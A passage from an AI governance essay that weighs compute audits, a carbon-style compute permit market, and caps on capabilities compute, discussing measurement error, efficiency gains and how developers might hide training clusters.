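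The draft considers a model's total FLOP too coarse for such an agreement, because the total doesn't show whether a government had approved the model or what it was used for. It also notes that when a fingerprint fails to match, the cause may be cheating or a software fault. An emissions authority can usually resolve this kind of problem by demanding more records, but two rival governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate, or the accused side could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction.

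### Trading compute permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Joel Christoph, proposes a market in compute permits as well as audits. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their combined compute for a given period. Developers would buy and sell permits within the cap. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with good assessments would need fewer permits. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and revenue from auctioning permits could pay for audit capacity in countries that lack it.

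Suppose a permit for 10^24 FLOP costs €100,000 and a developer plans a run of 10^26. It would pay €8 million for 80 permits with a risk multiplier of 0.8, or €15 million for 150 permits with a multiplier of 1.5, so it would gain by spending up to €7 million on safeguards that earned it the lower multiplier. Because every FLOP would have a price, developers far from a threshold would also have a reason to keep good records, though they would have a reason to hide some of their compute too.

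Christoph cites a fall of roughly 47% in the emissions the ETS covers, after a poor start in which governments issued too many permits. Other climate policies contributed to that fall. Christoph accepts that compute is not itself a harm, that permits would have to work alongside evaluations and incident reports, and that developers might split up their training runs. Christoph also worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research.

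Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for a compute cap than these caveats suggest. A carbon cap is meant to get steelmakers to make the same steel with less carbon. But a developer that learns to build the same model with a third of the compute needs only a third of the permits, and the model is just as dangerous. If efficiency tripled every year, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to hold developers to the same capabilities.

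Trading causes a separate problem for compute. When one power plant sells allowances to another, total emissions and total damage stay the same. If nine developers each sold permits for 10^25 FLOP to a tenth that already held the same amount, total compute would also stay the same, but one run of 10^26 FLOP could replace ten smaller ones and might produce a more capable model than any of those would have. A rich developer could also buy permits to keep rivals out, which is easier in a market with a handful of buyers than among the thousands of sites in the ETS.

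The risk multiplier would also bring back the subjective judgement that Christoph hopes to avoid by regulating compute. In the example, a single assessment is worth €7 million to the developer. Evaluators would face the same pressure as auditors of offset credits, who also judge something that nobody can measure directly. A permit market would therefore need a better measure of risk than a compute audit can provide.

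### Why other rules still need the figure

A compute audit can be useful even if compute is a poor guide to risk, because laws and agreements rely on the figure for other purposes. The EU, California and New York already use it to decide which developers have extra duties. Its use may soon expand, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announces California's next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026).

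Proposals to slow AI development depend more heavily on verification than emissions policy does. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all of these proposals, short of switching off the chips, require audited reports of how companies use their compute. Even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model internally, would fail if the company could break it on unmonitored chips. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall argument, but this step is hard to dispute.

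*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit based on such reports. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, for example at 15%. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research begins to accelerate itself.

These reports would count chip-hours, so auditors could avoid arguments over utilisation and recomputation. Auditors would instead have to decide which jobs count as capabilities work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) prefers overcounting to undercounting, much as emissions rules require conservative estimates.

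Such a cap can tolerate a larger measurement error than a threshold can. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chip time, a company with 500,000 chips could misreport about 65 million chip-hours every 90 days. An auditor could still tell whether the company had cut its capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%. But at 40% utilisation, the misreported hours could supply about nine training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

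Companies have begun to publish data about their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of the company's compute, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems to monitor such figures.

More efficient training would still weaken any agreement that relies on finding large clusters. backslashN raises this objection to Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share their training methods because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods, down from 3 × 10^26. For a secret project lasting 100 days, that would reduce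 the cluster from about 87,000 of the chips used in earlier examples to 29,000. Another threefold gain would reduce it to fewer than 10,000 chips, drawing about 10 megawatts, and a cluster that size is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.
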